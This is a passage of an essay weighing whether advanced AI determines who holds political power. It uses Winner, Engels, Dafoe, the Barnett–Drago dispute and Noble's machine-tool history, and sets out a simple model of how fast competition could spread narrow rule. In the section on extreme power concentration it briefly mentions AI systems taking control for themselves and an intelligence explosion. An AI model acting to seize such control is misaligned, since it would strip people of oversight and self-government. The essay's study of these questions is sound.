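# Does advanced AI determine who holds political power?

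## What would it mean for AI to determine who holds power?

Historians, philosophers and political scientists have long disagreed about how far technology determines the way societies govern themselves. Technological determinists hold that a technology develops largely by its own logic and pushes societies towards particular arrangements, while social constructivists hold that social groups and institutions decide what form a technology takes and how it affects people. Advanced AI, meaning systems that can do much of the work people now do, has revived the dispute because some writers expect it to leave a very small group in charge of almost everything.

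If AI determines who holds power, then two countries that get the same AI systems in the same year would end up ruled by the same kind of people. This would be true even if one country had independent courts, contested elections and strong trade unions, and the other had a single ruling party.

A strict determinist would say that advanced AI determines who holds political power, and a strict constructivist would say that it does not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of writing about AI catastrophe, describes strong determinism as the claim that technology follows its own internal logic and dictates social change. It argues that scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe still rest on this claim because they deal only superficially with institutions and interests. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner found both positions unsatisfactory.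 He rejected the idea that technology develops purely by its own internal dynamic and then shapes society. But he also thought that the usual corrective, "what matters is the social system around the machine", implied, if taken literally, that technical things do not matter at all.

Part of the disagreement comes from the scale at which people look. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice and research organisation 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said that scholars who study individual decisions closely tend to find choice, while those who study long stretches of history tend to find constraint. Both may be right about what they study. An outcome is contingent if the same technology could have led to a different one, given different choices, institutions or events. A particular law or design can be contingent even if the long-run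 direction is not.

### Power and authority

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They adapt this definition from the sociologist Max Weber. Political power is this ability applied to a society's common affairs, including its laws, taxes, police and armed forces.

Authority is decision-making power that others accept as rightful or that the law obliges them to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) describes a state as a *de facto* authority when it keeps public order and people generally obey it because many of them, or at least its officials, believe it has the right to command. An older version of the entry distinguishes this from political power, which works entirely through threats and offers and doesn't require those who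 comply to view it favourably. Thomas Hobbes and the legal philosopher John Austin, however, thought reliable obedience under threat of punishment was enough for authority. A state can be an effective authority without morally deserving obedience.

Power and authority don't always go together. An AI company that could cut off a ministry's software would have power over the ministry but no authority over it. A defence minister may have full legal authority over an automated weapons system but little power over it, if only the developer knows how to alter it. Rulers have so far needed some of each, because they rely on officials and soldiers who have to regard their orders as rightful, or at least as worth obeying. If software carried out the same orders, the opinions of officials and soldiers would matter less. AI might therefore shift power a great deal without changing anyone's formal authority.

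### Three layers of AI's architecture

"AI" covers several things that raise different political questions. One is the models and how engineers train them. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

The chips and data centres that models run on are harder to copy than the models themselves. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, the processing capacity for training and running models.

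There are also arrangements for command and access, which determine who may use a model, whose instructions it follows when instructions conflict, and who can change those rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes one such arrangement, in which the company gives each instruction an authority level and trains its models to put higher levels first. "Authority" here means only an instruction's rank. Users and developers cannot override a small set of hard rules, but they can change a larger set of defaults. Another company or a government could rank instructions differently for a similar model on the same chips.

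An argument about one of these layers need not apply to another. If advanced chips will always come from a handful of factories, then a few firms and states can withhold them. That doesn't mean one person will command the models that run on those chips, since one data centre can serve a parliament, a hospital and an army under separate rules. Conversely, when a developer publishes a model's parameters, everybody can have the model, but many people will still have to rent somebody else's chips to run it. Winner argued more generally in 1980 that some aspects of a single technological system may be flexible in their social effects and others completely intractable.

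But the layers affect one another. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, divide software agents slightly differently, into what agents run on, what they can know and what they optimise for, and argue that control at any level of the infrastructure shapes what is possible at the levels above. In one of their cases, Google announced in 2019 that it would redesign the interface for extensions in its Chrome browser. The redesign replaced a flexible way of intercepting web requests with a narrower one, which weakened ad blockers without banning them, though developers dispute by how much. The ad blocker uBlock Origin still works in full on Firefox, which kept the older interface. Similarly, rules about whose orders an AI model follows last only as long as the people who control the model and its hardware allow them to.

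### Invention, adoption and the distribution of power

The prediction that AI will concentrate power usually combines three claims: that someone will invent the technology, that societies will adopt it widely, and that adoption will produce a particular distribution of power. People often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the others.

Dafoe points out that some of the basic ideas behind neural networks, the kind of program on which current AI rests, had little effect for a long time because computing was too expensive. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, and somebody was very likely to make the breakthrough. This is a decent argument that the invention of modern AI was bound to happen within a certain period, but it has no bearing on who holds power.

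The adoption of a technology is easier to confuse with the distribution of power over it. In late 2024 the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard that has become shared infrastructure for AI agents. The major providers adopted it within twelve months, and Anthropic later donated it to a new body, the Agentic AI Foundation. Gamba and colleagues note that a board of platform providers makes the foundation's decisions and that user organisations have no formal standing. The speed of adoption suggests strong pressure towards some common standard. But a common standard does not require that particular board, and a foundation with seats for users could maintain the same one. In automated financial advice, another of their cases, the US securities regulator's rule-making gave objectors a formal channel.

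Claims about the distribution of power also differ in strength. A strong claim is that AI makes rule by a few inevitable in every society that adopts it. A weaker one is that AI only makes such rule more likely, in which case most societies might still avoid it. AI might also rule out one outcome without determining which of the others occurs. For example, if automated surveillance made secret organising impossible, it would rule out an underground revolution, but either an elected government or a junta could run the surveillance.

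Jenny Davis has a finer scale, on which an artefact may demand or refuse an action, or more weakly request, encourage, discourage or allow it. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) treats her work as an extension of Winner's. The effect may vary with the person. For example, the price of chips discourages a village council, but not Microsoft, from training its own large model.

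### Winner's distinction

Winner used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority in human associations, and what people do within those arrangements. He described two ways a technology can be political.

The effect of some technologies on power depends on their design. A similar device, built or placed differently, would have favoured other people, so explaining the effect requires finding out who could influence the design. Other technologies are inherently political, because properties that no redesign can remove tie them to a particular form of rule. For these, the decisive choice is whether to adopt them at all. Winner's clearest example was the atom bomb, which he thought needed a rigid chain of command under any regime.

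The claim that a technology is inherently political has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the technology requires certain social conditions as a practical rather than a logical necessity, in the way that a car requires wheels. In the weak version, the technology is strongly compatible with a form of rule but does not require it. Winner's example of the weak version was solar power, whose supporters thought it suited a decentralised democracy but did not claim that it required one.

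Winner also separated conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society around it. Training the most capable models may require a single, tightly secured project under a few managers, but the country outside could in principle still hold elections and change its laws. Winner doubted that people keep the two so separate. He cited a study of American business leaders who were used to command inside the firm and had grown impatient with "one man, one vote" outside it.

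Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester shows how hard it can be to classify a real case. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which cost more than $50,000 and saved about five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand. The number of tomato growers in California fell from roughly 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner held that the machines' size and cost made them compatible only with highly concentrated growing, which suggests that the technology required concentration. Yet he also reported that the later addition of electronic sorters changed the machine's effect on wealth and power, and that farmworkers' lawyers were suing the university for spending public money on research that served a few private interests. Perhaps small growers with a cooperative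 and a loan could have shared a harvester, but the history of one state cannot settle whether the machine required concentration.

### Same technology, different societies

A better test is to compare different societies that have the same technology and see whether the same kind of people gain power in each. The comparison should continue long enough to show whether any early differences last.

If outcomes keep differing among societies with the same technology, laws, institutions and choices must account for much of the result. The technology is the likelier cause when outcomes match from the start across societies with very different rulers. Sometimes societies diverge for a while and then converge. Dafoe argues that this happens because a new technology only makes a change possible, but military and economic competition forces societies to make it, since those that decline the advantage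 eventually lose out to those that take it.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa regime, which lasted between 200 and 250 years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. Japan kept to this policy until 1853, when Commodore Perry's American steamships arrived to open the country to trade. A revolution followed, and within decades Japan had the industry and arms to contest control of Asia. This is a striking example of convergence, but mostly in what a society adopts. Japan modernised under a restored emperor, while the United States, which had forced it open, was a republic. The case is therefore good evidence that a state could not do without steamships and cannon forever, but much weaker evidence about who would control them.

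One serious weakness of this test is the small number of cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology quadruples the chance of any one country becoming a dictatorship, from 5% to 20%. If five countries adopted it and did not influence one another, the chance that none became a dictatorship would still be about 33%, compared with 77% without the technology. A historian who found five surviving democracies would therefore have only modest evidence that the technology was harmless.

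Countries also influence one another. Dafoe concedes that most cases are less clear-cut than Japan's, because societies imitate those they look up to and prepare for threats before they arrive. If ten governments reorganise after watching an eleventh, their changes are not ten independent pieces of evidence that the technology required them.

A technology is also never quite the same in two places. With AI, this difficulty depends partly on how the technology is defined. If the rules of command and access count as part of the technology, then two countries with different rules do not have the same AI, and there is nothing to compare. If the rules count as part of society, it is almost trivially true that society decides. A sensible approach is to compare one layer at a time, asking whether societies with similar models and chips can set up different rules about whose orders the models follow,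 and whether they can keep those rules. The second question is hard to answer this early. Japan held out for about two centuries, but no country has lived with capable AI agents for more than a few years, so today's differences between countries may not last.

### Extreme power concentration

Power concentration is a shift of control over important decisions to a small group that others cannot hold to account. It comes in degrees, and much of it already exists. Stead and Hobbs call it extreme only if AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire power, the group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Rose Hadshar, in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, defines it as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. *Preparing for the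 Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the limiting case, in which almost all global power lies with one country, one company or even one person.

Those three are not equivalent. A country that dominated the world might still be a democracy at home, with power spread among its own citizens, but most of the world's people would be disempowered.

Many alarming outcomes would not meet these definitions. Hadshar points out that seizing control of one institution, even a national government, would not be enough, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions. Her definition also covers only humans who hold power, not AI systems that take control for themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that anyone who predicts a permanent outcome has to explain why the available means of correction would fail, because concentration of power alone does not establish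 permanence.

Determinism about extreme power concentration is therefore a strong claim. It requires that invention, adoption, the transfer of control to a few people and the failure of every correction all follow from the technology. If any one of these steps is contingent, so is the end result. Hadshar ranks extreme power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world but does not consider it inevitable. One route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research speed up their own improvement and carry one developer far ahead of the rest. Hadshar allows that this might never happen, or might end soon enough for other developers to catch up.

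## How could a technology force a form of rule on a society?

Anyone who thinks AI will put a few people in charge needs to explain how it would change the government. Technological determinists have proposed three ways a technology could do this. Some technologies may only work if everyone around them obeys a strict chain of command. Discoveries may come in a more or less fixed order, so that every society eventually has the same machines. States whose form of rule makes poor use of a technology may lose out to states that use it better. The evidence for these ideas varies a lot in quality, and only the last offers much reason to expect the same form of rule everywhere.

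### Operating requirements

In his 1872 essay "On Authority", Friedrich Engels argued against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority altogether, on the grounds that some technologies can't operate without it. As Winner recounts, Engels asked them to suppose that a revolution had already given workers the land and the factories, and to consider whether authority would have disappeared or only changed its form. In a cotton mill, the fibre passes through several operations in different rooms while a steam engine sets the pace, so the work stops unless everyone keeps regular hours and follows instructions. Engels thought railways and ships at sea imposed the same discipline, whoever owned them.

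Engels's argument is a good one for why people who work a large machine together need binding decisions, but a much weaker one about who should make them. He accepted that mill workers might settle some questions by majority vote, and insisted only that each worker would then have to obey the result. A mill could meet that requirement with either an elected or an appointed foreman, but different people would hold power in each case.

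Plato argued that a state, like a ship, needs a firm hand at the helm. But even a ship needs command only during certain activities. Pirates in the early eighteenth century elected their captains and could depose them, although they obeyed them in a chase or a battle, and Winner adds that a ship at the dock needs only a caretaker. Such a limited need is weak support for putting a whole society under command at all times.

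Marx and Engels disagreed about what the same machinery required. In the first volume of *Capital*, Marx argued that mechanisation would make the factory's hierarchical division of labour technically obsolete, though capitalists kept reproducing it. The historian Alfred Chandler later supplied far more evidence than either. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), which Winner discusses, he argued that American railways needed a hierarchy of salaried managers to supervise people and equipment over a wide area, and that small family firms mostly couldn't do this.

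Winner accepted that many large technical systems go well with central management. He doubted that evidence alone could show they require it, because defenders of self-management could point to assembly teams in Swedish car plants and worker-managed factories in Yugoslavia. The question is hard partly because people can disagree about what counts as a requirement. Suppose a self-managed refinery produced 5% less than a hierarchical one. Managers might call hierarchy a practical necessity, while workers might accept the 5% loss in exchange for a say in how the refinery runs.

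Nuclear weapons leave less room for this kind of bargaining, since junior officers can't be left to decide for themselves whether to use one. Winner worried that the habits and structures of nuclear command would "spill over" into politics, and he thought democracies had to work to prevent this. But he did not claim that strict command over the weapons must make the rest of the state authoritarian.

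So far, democracies with nuclear weapons seem mostly to have kept the strict command used for those weapons from spreading to the rest of government. Britain, France and India have had nuclear weapons for decades and still hold contested elections. China and North Korea were one-party states before they built theirs and remain so. The weapons did change who decides about nuclear war. An American president, for example, can order a strike without asking Congress. This is enormous power over one decision, but it left elections, courts and taxes roughly as they were. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but even this small sample is enough to reject the idea that strict command inside a technical system always spreads to the whole state.

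Strict command over a dangerous material is more likely to spread to the rest of society when the material itself spreads. Winner discussed a 1975 study by Russell Ayres of what might happen if power companies recycled plutonium from their reactors as fuel. Terrorists or criminals might steal some of it. To prevent theft or recover stolen plutonium, a government might want background checks, informers, wiretaps and even martial law. Ayres expected growing pressure to remove the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. France has made reactor fuel from recycled plutonium for decades and kept its courts and parliament, so the prediction has not held up well there.

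Ayres's reasoning could apply to AI if a model that anyone can copy became dangerous enough. A government might then argue for watching everyone who owned the hardware to run it. If the model were kept in a few guarded buildings, the government could limit the strict controls to those buildings.

AI also weakens Engels's original argument. Mill workers had to accept discipline because the machines could not run without them. A fully automated mill has no workers to discipline, so running it gives nobody a reason to command the population. Somebody still has to direct the machines, but the mill would run equally well for an owner, a ministry or a cooperative.

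### Order of discovery

Societies may have little choice about whether to live with a technology, even if it needs no particular government. The economist Robert Heilbroner took up this question in "Do Machines Make History?" (1967), starting from Marx's remark that the hand mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam mill a society with an industrial capitalist. He asked separately whether technologies arrive in a fixed sequence and whether a given technology imposes a particular social order.

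His answer about the sequence was broadly yes. Inventors often hit on the same thing at about the same time, technology rarely leaps far ahead of existing knowledge, and people can often predict its next steps. He was more cautious about the social order. He thought machinery shaped the make-up of the workforce and the hierarchy of supervision at work, which is a much narrower claim than saying it determines who runs the state. He also limited the theory to a historical period when competition had freed technical change from earlier restraints and public bodies were still poorly equipped to guide it. On that view, technology would determine less about society if public institutions improved.

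Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) allow for much less choice in *The future of AI is already written*. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides now. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the water, but it will still reach the valley floor.

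Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous inventions as part of their evidence. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, rectangular street grids, currency, and a monarch who ruled over a hereditary nobility and tax officials.

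Barnett and colleagues concede that people sometimes reject a technology, but think this works only when a substitute does the job about as well for nearly the same price. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from foreign competitors in the early nineteenth century, just as Catholic monarchies had failed to stop Protestantism by censoring printers. Barnett and colleagues put AI in the same class as nuclear weapons because they expect it to raise productivity in almost every kind of work, leaving any nation that refused it far behind.

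Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, answers them almost point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He agrees that inventions depend on earlier inventions and that several people often reach the same one, but he denies that this fixes the order in which branches of technology develop. For example, defences against cyberattacks do not have to come after the attacks. This seems right, and the order matters for politics. A society that gets secure private messaging ten years before mass surveillance is in a different position from one that gets them the other way round, even if both end up with the same two technologies.

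Drago's best historical case is the wheel. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs. Carts may not have been worth using on Mexican terrain, in which case the efficient solution depends on local circumstances. Otherwise, the Aztec case shows that societies can ignore a useful technology for a very long time. Either way, two isolated societies did not converge on wheeled transport, and carts came to Mexico with the Spanish conquest. Drago also mentions Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years.

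Drago's other main case is renewable energy. For a long time it could not compete with fossil fuels, but governments and investors supported it because of the damage fossil fuels did, and it now competes on cost. This shows that people can build a substitute that the market would not have produced so soon. It doesn't quite refute Barnett and colleagues, who accept that people can steer technology where substitutes exist. The two sides still disagree about whether AI that assists workers can be a good enough substitute for AI that replaces them. Barnett and colleagues think it can't, because a cleaner with better tools still has to be in the room, while a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago thinks assistive AI could stay competitive for a long time, but only if people develop it while ordinary workers still have the money to buy it.

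He also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable. If people develop a technology, the position's defenders can say that it offered a decisive advantage, and if people don't, they can say that the advantage was too small or that not enough time has passed. Barnett and colleagues are open to this complaint when they call human cloning an apparent counterexample but say that one generation is too short to tell. Their theory could still be testable if they stated in advance how large an advantage has to be and how long people can resist it. Nuclear weapons would then give a mixed result. Several states built them, but Germany and Japan have not, although they have the industry to do so, and South Africa dismantled its own.

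Drago's suggestion that people who believe in inevitability have no reason to recruit is less convincing. Barnett and colleagues say openly that the choice is between hastening automation and waiting for others to do it, and a person can sensibly try to hasten what is coming anyway. But this reply weakens their position, because if a company can bring full automation forward by a few years while other technologies keep to their old schedule, it changes the order in which technologies arrive.

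Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that full automation is inevitable, it doesn't follow that any particular people will rule. They predict material abundance, longer lives and an age of invention, but don't say who will own the machines or make the laws. They address government only by comparing the two monarchies in 1519, from which they conclude that certain social structures must emerge at certain stages of development. Drago points out that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the bureaucratic state. Even within Europe, Spain's contemporaries included the Venetian republic and some Swiss cantons that made decisions in open-air assemblies of their male citizens.

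A technological determinist could accept the prediction of full automation and still draw a far more pessimistic political conclusion. How a society produces its wealth seems to affect how its rulers behave. Rulers who live off oil or minerals can concentrate on controlling the wells and mines and pay less attention to how they treat everyone else, a pattern economists call the resource curse. If AI did all the valuable work, a government would depend on its citizens even less than an oil state does. People would then have to rely on their rulers' kindness, or on whatever power they still had that didn't come from their economic value.

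This argument is better than one based on abundance alone because it gives a reason why rulers would behave differently. But the resource curse has exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when companies found oil in its waters, and it stayed one. Institutions that exist before the wealth arrives may survive it. The comparison with full automation is imperfect, though, because Norway still needed its people's labour.

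### Competitive selection

Competition could affect the form of rule more directly. Dafoe's argument about military and economic competition, which he calls "military-economic adaptationism", can apply to ways of organising people as well as to machines. Some combinations of the two produce more wealth or military strength than others. If rivals have to copy the strongest combinations, the surviving societies will eventually look alike, even if nobody wanted that.

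Farming may be an example of a technology that spread despite making people worse off. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the health and welfare of the median person probably fell during the long stretch between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Farming societies spread anyway, possibly because they could feed more soldiers than their neighbours could.

The mechanism also supports Dafoe's view that determinism holds better at large scales and constructivism at small ones. Competition needs time and several rivals to remove weak arrangements, so it may hardly operate in one workshop over a few years. Constructivists who looked closely at the early bicycle or aeroplane found competing visions and dead ends, and nobody at the time knew how the machine would turn out. Dafoe objects that they then dismissed claims about long-run patterns, which their methods could not test. He also fears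 that people who ignore such patterns will waste their efforts where the system fully offsets them.

But a large-scale pattern can hold without determining who rules. Dafoe's examples include Germany and Japan, whose economies he says returned to their prewar growth paths less than a decade after the devastation of the Second World War. Their political systems, however, changed. Japan and West Germany became democracies under Allied occupation, while East Germany became a one-party state for forty years. The two German states had inherited much the same technology, but their politics differed because different armies had occupied them.

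Individuals may also matter more than the large-scale pattern suggests. Dafoe said he moved to Google DeepMind partly because, in crises, a lot depends on the ideas and character of a few key people. If those people could use AI to entrench themselves, the chance effects of their personalities might last long enough to show up in the large-scale pattern.

Political scientists call a world with no government above the states "anarchy". "Anarchy as Architect", a 2024 article in International Studies Quarterly by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe, is about how competitive pressure and technology affect the internal structure of states. Competition could determine who rules only if it pushed states to adopt a technology and then pushed the adopters towards the same internal structure.

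There is decent evidence that competition between states speeds up their adoption of technology. *Technological Change and the International System* (2021) finds that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when the international system was less concentrated and therefore more competitive. Governments' policies to promote adoption were also related to their worries about rising competition. These findings fit Dafoe's account well, and suggest that the pressure to adopt might ease if one state got far ahead of the rest.

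The evidence on internal structure is more mixed. Spruyt (1994) argues in *Institutional selection in international relations* that sovereign territorial states had competitive advantages over other ways of organising politics. They standardised weights and measures as part of an economic rationalisation that went together with a greater capacity to wage war. But such states can have many kinds of ruler. Eighteenth-century France and Britain were both sovereign territorial states, yet France had a monarch who claimed absolute power and Britain had a parliament that controlled taxation.

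*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that competition leads to larger but more decentralised empires in low-density systems of states, and to larger and more centralised states in high-density systems, as long as independence is valuable. On this account, competition can speed up centralisation only where states already have reasons to prefer direct rule. Predicting the effect of AI would therefore require knowing what those reasons are and whether AI strengthens them.

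Competition between countries can also benefit citizens without making their country more democratic. In a model from *Interstate Competition and Political Stability*, rulers invest in public goods because workers and capital could otherwise leave for a neighbouring country. Citizens then have less reason to fight for democracy, and rulers have less reason to resist it. Postwar data fit the model, as countries with financially open neighbours had fewer changes in their level of democracy. But these rulers treat people well to keep their labour, so the protection might fade if AI could do the work. People could then lose influence without anyone seizing power.

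### How fast could competition change who rules?

Whether competition matters for AI depends heavily on how large the advantage is. Suppose a small group controls the government in some states (narrow rule), while power is spread widely in the others (broad rule). Let output grow at a continuous rate g under broad rule and g + s under narrow rule, so that s is the growth advantage of narrow rule.

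After t years, narrowly ruled output has multiplied by e^((g+s)t) and broadly ruled output by e^(gt). Dividing one by the other removes g. If p is the narrowly ruled states' share of world output, and p₀ their share at the start, then:

p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × e^(st)

The left-hand side is the share expressed as odds. Going from a share of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 90% (odds of 9 to 1) requires the odds to grow 81-fold, which takes ln(81)/s years, or about 4.39/s.

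| Growth advantage of narrow rule (s) | Years from 10% to 50% of world output | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 110 | 220 |
| 10% a year | 22 | 44 |
| 50% a year | 4 | 9 |

At 2%, the change would take longer than public railways have existed. Other technologies would probably appear in that time and alter s, perhaps more than once, so we could hardly say that the original technology had determined the outcome. At 50%, legislatures and treaty negotiators would barely have time to respond. But an advantage that large would require economic growth unlike anything in history, and broadly ruled states would have to miss out on most of it.

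This last condition is easy to overlook. Barnett and colleagues may well be right that countries without AI will fall far behind countries with it, but s measures the advantage of narrow rule, not the advantage of adopting AI. Suppose adopters grow 10% a year faster than countries that refuse AI, while narrowly ruled adopters grow only 1% a year faster than broadly ruled ones. In 44 years, adopters would go from 10% to 90% of world output. If narrowly and broadly ruled countries started with equal shares of adopters' output, the narrowly ruled share would rise from 50% to about 61% in that time. AI would have spread through most of the world economy, and many of the countries using it would still be broadly ruled.

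The advantage could also lie with broad rule, which would make s negative. With s at −2%, narrowly ruled states that began with 10% of world output would have about 1.5% after a century. The Atlantic Council's *In an age of great-power competition, democracy is an advantage* makes a case of this kind, arguing that the state or alliance with the larger economic base usually wins a long competition if it can mobilise its resources in time and keep doing so. That pattern comes from economies that ran on the work of very large numbers of people, so it may be a poor guide to an economy that runs on AI. Nobody can yet measure s for advanced AI, and even its sign is uncertain.

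Governments might also act on a mistaken estimate of s. For a while in the twentieth century, the Soviet planned economy looked as though it might outperform market economies, so quite a few people in the West favoured central planning. If their governments had followed this advice, competition would have spread an arrangement that turned out to be less productive. Imitation spreads an arrangement much faster than the decline of rivals does, but it depends on what people believe about the advantage, and they can be wrong for decades.

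States can also change the advantage, s, deliberately. Suppose narrow rule has an advantage of 10% a year because its rulers can use AI in ways that broadly ruled states forbid. Ten years later, all the main powers agree to limit those uses, which cuts the advantage to 2%. Narrowly ruled states would then reach 90% of world output after about 180 years instead of 44. The hard part would be getting the states that benefit most to sign and comply.

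Conquest can work in the other direction, and much faster. After the same ten years, narrowly ruled states would have about 23% of world output. If they then conquered countries that produced another 20%, their share would immediately rise to 43%, a gain that would otherwise take about nine years. An advantage in weapons could therefore matter more than one in growth. But victors don't always install their own kind of regime in the countries they conquer, and conquest can also spread democracy, as it did after 1945 when democracies replaced the dictatorships in Japan and West Germany.

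The calculation also assumes that no country changes its form of rule from within. Suppose revolutions, reforms and lost elections move 1% of narrowly ruled output to broad rule every year, with no movement the other way. The narrowly ruled share then settles at 1 − 0.01/s, where s is narrow rule's annual growth advantage, instead of climbing towards 100%. The share eventually falls to zero if the advantage is 1% or less, and settles at 50% if it is 2% and at 90% if it is 10%. A modest growth advantage therefore gives narrow rule most of the world's output only if its rulers are very hard to remove, and AI might make them harder to remove even if it did nothing for their growth.

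## How can societies change what a technology does to power?

A state that has to adopt a technology to keep up with its rivals can often still choose between several workable versions, which may favour different people. Social constructivists study how one version gets chosen over the others. Their case studies suggest that people can change how a technology affects who holds power, but much more easily while the technology is new.

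### How a design wins

*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, applies a rule from the sociology of science to machines. David Bloor had argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. They can't explain the belief in X-rays by saying that X-rays exist, because some physicists also believed in N-rays, which don't. Similarly, "it worked better" can't fully explain why a design won. Sociologists have to ask who thought it worked, and for what purpose.

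Pinch and Bijker's main example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the usual model was the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel made the bicycle faster but gave the rider farther to fall.

The method starts by identifying the "relevant social groups", those for whom the machine has a particular meaning. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists four for the Ordinary bicycle: producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. The researcher then describes the machine as each group saw it. Many young men liked the Ordinary partly because riding it took nerve, while others saw a dangerous machine that women could hardly ride in a long skirt. Pinch and Bijker call this variation in meaning "interpretative flexibility". It affects design because each group wants a different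 problem solved. Manufacturers had reason to enlarge the wheel for racers and to shrink it for nervous riders.

The last step is to find out how the disagreement ended. Pinch and Bijker call this ending "closure". Sometimes people simply declare a problem solved, as in advertisements that call a bicycle safe. In other cases they adopt a design as the answer to a different problem. Dunlop thought of the air tyre as a way to reduce vibration, but sports cyclists did not mind vibration, and many people found the tyre ugly and impractical. It won them over because it was faster. By 1898, after 19 years of experiments, "safety bicycle" meant a machine with low wheels, a chain driving the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

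The air tyre is good evidence that a design's success depends on who has to be persuaded. It is weaker evidence that physical performance doesn't matter, because the racers changed their minds when they saw the tyre's speed, which persuasion couldn't have given a solid tyre.

The method also has trouble with unequal power. Klein and Kleinman object in *The Social Construction of Technology* that it neglects social structure, and Rosen objects in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* that it includes too little about the groups themselves and their wider context. A Victorian manufacturer who ignored women lost customers to one who didn't, but people under police surveillance can't switch to another force, so their dislike of the equipment puts much less pressure on its designers.

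### Machine tools and the control of work

In *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued in 2011), the historian David Noble studied a design that affected authority more directly. Skilled machinists ran the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts, and their skill gave them a good deal of control over the work. After the Second World War, engineers developed several ways to automate these machines.

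One way to automate machine tools was record-playback, which General Electric built in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made a part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it could then repeat. Another was numerical control, in which a programmer described the shape of the part mathematically and converted the description into commands for the cutting tool. Record-playback still needed a machinist to make the first part well. With numerical control, managers could move the planning to an office and leave the machinist to watch the machine.

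Numerical control became the standard, but Noble denied that this was because it was technically superior. He thought large corporations, the military, the universities and engineers' beliefs about progress had shaped the technology. The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on numerical control from 1949 to 1959. According to *Social Choice in Machine Design*, lecture notes on Noble's work, the military spent $62 million on development alone. The early machines, according to the same notes, performed poorly, partly because their designers underestimated how much machinists knew, and cost too much for small firms.

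But numerical control had technical advantages too. EBSCO, a reference publisher, attributes the technology's success both to its ability to automate general-purpose machine tools and to the greater control it gave managers. A recording can only repeat a cut that somebody has already made, a serious limitation for aircraft parts with complicated curves. For simpler parts, the two methods are harder to compare, because we don't know how good record-playback would have become had it received anything like $62 million of public money. Noble's history is therefore better evidence that early funding set the direction of development than that the losing design was just as good.

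Noble's critics also doubted that numerical control took skill away from workers. In a letter to the New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the president of a machine-tool software company, wrote that bureaucratic plants like those in aerospace had fewer than 10% of the installed machines. Kuttner wrote that the typical user was a small job shop, and thought the machines increased workers' skill there. Kuttner had a commercial interest, but the point is a good one. If the same design separated planning from cutting in an aircraft plant and kept them together in a job shop, then how each firm organised its work mattered at least as much as the design. James Fallows, reviewing the book, admired its history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers.

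Later evidence also suggests that institutions can change a technology's effects after its design is settled. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* compares industries with different exposure to computerised numerical control between 1970 and 2010. The more exposed industries raised their productivity and cut production jobs, but union members were shielded from the job losses. The unions had affected which workers lost their jobs, even though they had not changed the machines.

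Noble did not think workers could gain power just by inventing a better machine. In his preface to the reissue, he wrote that alternative technologies reflect changes in social relations and don't cause them. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to solve a political problem through design, because the people who most need a different design are usually the least able to get it built.

Winner describes a manufacturer who adopted new machines for reasons other than cost. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines in his Chicago reaper factory at an estimated cost of $500,000. They let him replace the skilled moulders who had organised the local union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and he abandoned them after three years. By then the union was gone, and it did not return.

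### The dispute over Robert Moses's bridges

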